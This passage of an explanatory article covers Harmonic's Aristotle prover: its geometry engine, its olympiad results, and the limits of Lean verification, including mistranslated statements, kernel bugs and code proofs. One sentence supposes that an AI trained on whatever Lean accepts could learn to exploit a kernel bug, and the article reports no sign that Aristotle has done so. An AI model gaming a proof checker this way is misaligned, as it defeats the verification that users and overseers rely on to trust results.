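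One part of Yuclid applies geometric rules, such as "two triangles with two pairs of equal angles are similar". It starts with the facts given in the problem and keeps adding conclusions until it reaches the goal or can add nothing new.

The other part does algebra. Many geometric facts are linear equations, or become linear after a change of variables. For example, AB/CD = EF/GH becomes

$$\log AB - \log CD - \log EF + \log GH = 0.$$

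Yuclid uses Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations by adding multiples of one to another, to test whether a new equation follows from the known ones. If x − y = 0 and y + z = 90, adding the two gives x + z = 90. Conclusions from the rules can add new equations, which can then yield facts that other rules need. Yuclid saves the partly solved system so it doesn't have to start again each time an equation is added.

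Yuclid also keeps a table of equations in squared lengths, an addition to the original AlphaGeometry. This lets it express perpendicularity as a linear equation:

$$AB \perp CD \iff AC^2 + BD^2 = AD^2 + BC^2.$$

If A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0), C = (1, 2) and D = (1, −3), then AB is horizontal and CD is vertical, so they are perpendicular. AC² + BD² = 5 + 18 = 23, and AD² + BC² = 10 + 13 = 23. If D moves to (2, −3), the lines are no longer perpendicular, and the sums become 18 and 26. The rule works in general because the first sum minus the second equals twice the dot product of the vectors from A to B and from D to C, which is zero exactly when the lines are perpendicular. If D = A, the rule reduces to Pythagoras' theorem.

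Before it starts reasoning, Yuclid uses a diagram with numerical coordinates to find the rules worth trying. It keeps a rule for particular points only if the rule's hypotheses and conclusion are all true in the diagram. In the first example above, AC² is 5 and BC² is 13, so Yuclid would not try a rule that requires AC = BC. A fact can be true in one diagram by coincidence, so Yuclid still has to derive the hypotheses before it can use the rule.

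Harmonic tested Yuclid on AG-30, a set of 30 olympiad-level problems from the AlphaGeometry study. With the diagrams already built, Yuclid solved 17 problems in about 0.4 seconds on one processor core. On the other 13, it ran out of new facts to derive. Yuclid can also use the law of sines, which solves one more problem but makes the program about ten times slower, so Harmonic recommends leaving this option off.

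### Auxiliary points

Many geometry proofs need an auxiliary point, one that the problem doesn't mention. For example, suppose a triangle has AB = AC and the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Adding the midpoint M of BC creates two triangles, ABM and ACM, with the same three side lengths, so the angles at B and C must be equal. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original AlphaGeometry's deduction engine solved 14 of 30 problems alone, and 25 when a language model was added to suggest such points.

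The technical report doesn't explain how Aristotle chooses auxiliary points. Harmonic's *Introducing Yuclid+Newclid 3.0* says that Yuclid needs an AI model to supply them when its deductions are not enough, and that Harmonic used synthetic data to train Aristotle to do this. Newclid is the open-source program that runs Yuclid and writes out its proofs. Harmonic released the algorithm that generates the synthetic data, but the announcement gives no success rate for the trained model.

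Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much the model contributes. Duan, Liang and colleagues showed in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* that even adding points at random can reach human silver-medalist level on olympiad geometry. A fast engine helps any such method because it can test many suggestions quickly.

### How Harmonic ran the olympiad test

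Harmonic translated the main statements of the olympiad problems into Lean by hand. According to the technical report, people formalized nothing else for the test, and Aristotle translated all the lemmas itself.

Five of the six problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. A language model with access to basic mathematical programming tools proposed answers, which became part of the formal statements.

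| Problem | Task | Answer in Harmonic's statement | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find how many of n lines covering a triangle of grid points can be "sunny" (not parallel to three given lines) | 0, 1 or 3 | yes |
| 2 | Prove that a line is tangent to a circle | no answer needed | yes, with the geometry solver |
| 3 | Find the smallest constant for bonza functions | 4 | yes |
| 4 | Find all possible first terms of the divisor sequence | 6 · 12ᵃ · m, where m shares no factor with 10 | yes |
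| 5 | Find when each player can win a game with a parameter λ | Alice wins if λ > 1/√2, Bazza if λ < 1/√2 | yes |
| 6 | Find the fewest tiles that leave one uncovered square in every row and column of a 2025 × 2025 grid | blank | no |

In *Harmonic* (Meiburg, 2025), a discussion thread among Lean users, Joseph Myers asked whether the AI had received the problems in "easy mode", with the answers included. Tudor Achim replied that a separate system had proposed the answers and the prover saw only the final answer, without any reasoning. This seems a fair test of the whole system, because AI still had to find each answer and a proof then confirmed it. But Achim declined to explain how the separate system worked. Emily Riehl asked how long the process had taken and whether that system had written whole statements or only the answers, but the thread contains no reply.

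Myers also said the olympiad's organizers had been ready to provide Lean versions of the problems, but that the AI teams wanted them only in English. Harmonic and ByteDance each wrote their own formal statements. This makes their results harder to compare, because one version of a problem can be easier to prove than another.

For its best performance, Harmonic used a model with more than 200 billion parameters and ran many copies of the lemma pipeline in parallel, each of which could revise its lemmas several times. The model also kept training on its own attempts during the test. Aristotle solved five of the six problems, and a human contestant with full marks on five would have won a gold medal. It failed on Problem 6, as did the other AI systems that reached this level. Harmonic's published statement of that problem has a `sorry` where the answer should be, so it is unclear whether Aristotle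 failed to find the answer or found it and couldn't prove it.

The technical report analyzes only the four solutions outside geometry. For Problem 1, Aristotle avoided a fact that is obvious in a picture but awkward to prove in Lean, that a line can cross at most two sides of a triangle. It used an algebraic argument about permutations instead. For Problem 5, it introduced the function

$$f(k) = \frac{k\sqrt{2}}{2k-1}.$$

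If Alice chooses 0 on each turn before her kth, she can win on her kth turn whenever λ > f(k). As k grows, f(k) falls toward 1/√2, so she can win for any λ above 1/√2 if she waits enough turns.

In the discussion thread, Justin Asher counted about 96,000 characters in Aristotle's proof of Problem 1 and 98,000 in its proof of Problem 5, compared with 47,000 for the longest olympiad solution in a collection of earlier formalizations. Myers, who wrote the two longest solutions in Mathlib's archive, pointed out that reviewers there shorten proofs and that contributors move generally useful lemmas into the main library. An AI system has to include everything in its own file, so length alone is weak evidence of how good its reasoning is.

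The technical report says that the lemma pipeline "meaningfully" improves on the search alone, but gives no numbers. It doesn't say how many of the problems the search could have solved without lemmas, how many rounds of revision each problem took, or whether a smaller model would have been enough.

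## What the formal check guarantees

Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, has said that Aristotle produces no hallucinations (false statements that an AI presents as fact) in the domains it supports. Harmonic says on its current product page, *Aristotle*, that "a result never rests on the AI being right". Achim and co-founder Vlad Tenev also argue that verification matters more for trust than interpretability (research into how a model arrives at its output). If Lean has checked a proof, a user doesn't need to know how the model found it.

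A Harmonic employee wrote on Hacker News that a finished Lean proof leaves no doubt, "assuming you have formalized the statement correctly". This also requires that the proof is complete, that Lean's kernel is sound, and that Lean has actually checked the answer.

### What the final check looks for

Appendix B of the technical report, *Aristotle*, describes a final check in which Lean runs the self-contained file, checks for kernel errors and lists the axioms used. The search proves many goals separately, so this run confirms that the proofs fit together. The axioms are listed because any Lean file can declare new ones. A file could declare Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would raise no error. Mathlib's proofs rely on only three standard axioms, so any other axiom in the list needs an explanation.

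Nothing in this check compares the Lean statement with the original problem in English.

### Whether the statement is right

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has worked with Lean for years, gives an example on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). This statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}, \quad n \ge 3 \;\to\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

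The statement that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy a³ + b³ = c³ is false in Lean, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed.

This mistake would do little harm, because nobody can prove the statement and Aristotle's search could disprove it. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is worse. If the translation had added the condition c < a, then aⁿ alone would be larger than cⁿ, so the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would certify the proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) makes the same point with an example in which a translator turns "odd" into "prime" and the Lean code still compiles. It calls reliable translation a major open problem.

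For the 2025 olympiad, people at Harmonic wrote the six main statements by hand, and anyone who reads Lean can compare them with the published problems. Harmonic's later products also accept plain English, which AI translates into a formal statement. A user who can't read Lean has to trust that translation, even though Lean checks the proof. The founders' argument about interpretability doesn't cover the translation, because Lean can't check whether the model translated the question correctly.

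Users who read Lean can check the statement themselves, and it is usually much shorter than its proof. But a statement can still depend on a lot of code. Buzzard reports that a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom Math proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

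Buzzard considers the proof the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is correct. That is reasonable for this theorem, which says that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a definition described the wrong group, the right group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a proof would not show whether the list also included groups that don't belong on it.

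Sometimes the Lean code doesn't cover a paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4.

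### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, news spread that Aristotle had solved problem 124 on a website that collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was correct, but the problem has two versions and Aristotle had proved the easier one.

Both versions start with a finite set of integers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The set {3, 4, 7} qualifies, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of these numbers, using each power of each number at most once.

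In the easier version, the powers include d⁰ = 1. The harder version allows only exponents of at least k, where k ≥ 1, and requires the numbers in the set to have no common factor. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page from a library of conjectures written in Lean, lists the two versions as separate theorems. It credits Boris Alexeev, using Aristotle, with the easier version and names no solver for the harder one.

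Allowing the power 1 makes a short proof possible by giving the argument the starting point it needs. Take any power x > 1 of a number in the set. For each d, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, all the powers below x together add up to at least x − 1. Suppose sums of the smaller powers cover every integer from 0 up to their total, T. Adding x to each of these sums covers every integer from x to T + x, and there is no gap because T is at least x − 1. Starting from the 1s and repeating this step covers every positive integer.

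Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, explained the difference in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread among Lean users started by Nguyễn (2025). The harder version comes from a 1996 paper that Erdős wrote with three co-authors, and the easier one from two 1997 problem collections. Bloom compared the easier version to a competition problem and doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously. He also speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the question in 1997.

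Lean certified a correct proof for a question that Erdős did ask in print, but the announcement misleadingly suggested that the whole problem was solved. Earlier in the same thread, Buzzard had asked for two checks that Lean can't do. He wanted someone who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement, and he wanted a check that the literature didn't already contain a solution.

### How often AI-written statements are faithful

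*Euclean* (2026) describes a system that translates geometry problems into Lean. The system's developers used it to create about 178,000 formal statements, and gave Aristotle 100 statements chosen at random. Aristotle proved 25 that the developers considered usable, and neither proved nor refuted another 19. That leaves 56, which the developers excluded because Aristotle refuted them, they had a concrete counterexample, or an obvious mistranslation had made them trivial.

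One problem in the Euclean data shows how easily a translation can go wrong. HOW, BOW and DAH are equilateral triangles in a plane, with WO = 7 and AH = 2, and D, A and B lie on a line in that order. The task is to find BA, which is 11. If a translation left out the words "in that order", BA could also be 13. The theorem "BA = 11" would then be false, and Aristotle could refute it.

The trivial statements are more troubling, because Lean would accept proofs of them. Someone had to notice that they no longer expressed the original problems. The 25 successes may not all be faithful either, and the developers call the result only a rough signal of quality. In a separate test, graduate students judged translations of 180 of the harder problems. All the translations compiled, but the first one was faithful for only 49% of problems. At least one of five translations was faithful for 73%.

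In *AIProver*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested about 40 systems on a harder task. Each system received 771 research-level theorems with their proofs in English, and had up to four attempts to write each theorem and its proof in Lean.

| System | Compiles | Faithful statement with complete proof |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | 43.2% | 18.4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
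| Numina-Lean-Agent with Codex | 100% | 44.5% |
| AIProver with Claude Code | 100% | 79.8% |

For every theorem, Numina-Lean-Agent produced at least one file that compiled, but it met the full standard on fewer than half. The judges accepted Aristotle's statements for 18.5% of theorems, and almost all of these also had a complete proof. Among the files that compiled, the main problem was the translation of the statement, not the proof.

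The judges were two AI models. Most of the theorems came from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, so each judge could compare the new Lean version with the existing formal one. Each judge also compared the original English with an English translation of the Lean. A result counted only if it passed all four comparisons, which may have excluded some faithful statements. Jana and colleagues were also testing their own system against its competitors. The percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gap between the share of statements that compiled and the share judged faithful is too large to dismiss.

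### Missing steps and kernel bugs

An incomplete proof is easy to detect because `sorryAx` appears in its list of axioms. Aristotle also tends to report gaps in its proofs. In the larger of its two failed runs in *LeanMarathon*, the summary that came with the file identified both missing parts.

A kernel bug could be more serious, because every Lean proof depends on the kernel. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs, either of which could have let hostile code get a false theorem accepted.

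Patrick Hulin found one of the bugs with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean (2026) release notes of 22 July. It was a threat only when hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel, and such code could already cheat in cruder ways. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

The other bug could get past comparator. skybrian quotes the developers' timeline in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and it contained no `sorry`. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers released a fix within about an hour.

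The main defense is to check proofs with a second, independently written program. One such checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had an unrelated one. According to the Lean (2026) release notes of 28 July, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug shortly before. Getting a false proof past two checkers is much harder than getting it past one, but it is possible. The Lean notes for a later release confirm that some kernel bugs can get past comparator unless the user also runs an external checker.

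An honest mistake in a proof is very unlikely to trigger a bug of this kind. The risk is somewhat greater with AI, since a system that learns from whatever Lean accepts could learn to exploit a bug if it found one. There is no sign that Aristotle has done so. The final check described in the 2025 technical report relies on Lean alone, but Harmonic published its olympiad proofs, so anyone can recheck them with a repaired kernel and a second checker.

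Rechecking isn't always so easy. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Even a bug-free kernel is only as reliable as the logic it implements. Lean uses a form of type theory, in which a proof is an object whose type is the theorem. Hales cites 1997 work by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory of this kind, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some additional axioms. A contradiction in that version would therefore imply a contradiction in the extended set theory, which few mathematicians expect.

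An error in Lean's kernel is a much smaller worry than an error in the formal statement. Lean also catches ordinary errors that people miss. Three of OpenAI's 722 papers have been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

### Geometry and other output outside Lean

The guarantee covers only what Lean has checked, and the technical report leaves unclear whether that includes the solution to Problem 2 of the 2025 olympiad, the geometry problem. According to the report, Aristotle's geometry solver, Yuclid, works outside Lean, but the reference list describes Harmonic's public repository as containing Lean statements and proofs for Problems 1 to 5. Harmonic says it requires machine-verified solutions in geometry too, but the report doesn't name the program that verified this one or explain how a Yuclid solution would become a Lean proof.

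If the repository contains a complete Lean proof of Problem 2, the kernel supports that solution just as it supports the others, even if the idea came from Yuclid. If only Yuclid checked the solution, its correctness depends on Yuclid's rules and code.

*Euclean* lists several weaknesses in AlphaGeometry, the basis for Harmonic's solver. AlphaGeometry uses a numerical diagram to decide orientation, such as whether three points run clockwise. It also checks some conditions, such as that points are not on one line, by inspecting an internal data structure instead of proving them formally.

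Another objection is that AlphaGeometry's rule that angles APB and AQB are equal whenever A, B, P and Q lie on a circle can fail. If P and Q are on opposite sides of AB, the angles could be 70° and 110°. The objection is weaker if the program measures directed angles and ignores multiples of 180°, because those two angles then count as equal.

Yuclid may not have these weaknesses, and its numerical check of each rule blocks many bad deductions. But a theorem must hold for every diagram that fits the problem, and a faulty rule could still give a conclusion that is true in only some of those diagrams.

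Geometry proofs no longer have to be done outside Lean. In the Euclean test, Aristotle proved 25 geometry theorems stated with Mathlib's definitions, so the kernel could check the proofs as usual.

The guarantee also doesn't cover Aristotle's English explanations. In Lau's test on the Grasshopper problem, the summary described a missing step that turns out to be false.

### What a proof about code covers

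As of October 2026, Harmonic's code checker uses a fixed compiler that contains no AI to translate C programs and Verilog chip designs into Lean. The compiler also translates any assertions, which are conditions the programmer wrote into the code. If the user describes a property in plain English instead, AI writes the Lean theorem. In both cases, AI then searches for a proof, and Lean's kernel checks it.

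Each property comes back with one of three results:

- Proved, with a list of the assumptions that the proof depends on.
- Refuted, with a counterexample that the user can run on the original code.
- Unresolved, if Aristotle could not settle it.

A refutation is the easiest result to trust, because the user can watch the code fail. A proof covers every possible input, which testing rarely can, but it covers only the stated property. Harmonic's product page gives the example of Heartbleed, a bug discovered in 2014 that let attackers read private data from a server's memory. The property in the example is "The response is never longer than the request." A server that never responds satisfies this property, and so does one that sends back private data no longer than the request.

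Harmonic offers proofs that a C program has no undefined behavior, which is any operation whose result the language doesn't specify, such as reading past the end of an array. Such a proof rules out a large class of security bugs, but it doesn't show that the program's output is correct. A sorting program could put every list in the wrong order without any undefined behavior.

In one of Harmonic's customer accounts, Mitchell Clark of the DIII-D National Fusion Facility says that Aristotle reproduced an algorithm from the facility's plasma control system in four hours and verified the safety of the C code. That verification likewise doesn't establish that the algorithm controls a plasma well. For LibTomMath, a C library for arithmetic with large numbers, Harmonic reports code that is 31–38% faster and proved against the same specification. This proof goes beyond safety to cover what the code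 computes.

Every proof is about the Lean translation of a program. The compiler that produces this translation could misrepresent some feature of C, in which case the theorem would describe a slightly different program. Such an error would be easier to reproduce and fix because the compiler always translates the same code in the same way. The program that runs also depends on an ordinary C compiler, outside libraries and the hardware, and a chip depends on the tools that turn Verilog into circuits. Users therefore need to check that the listed assumptions hold on their own systems.
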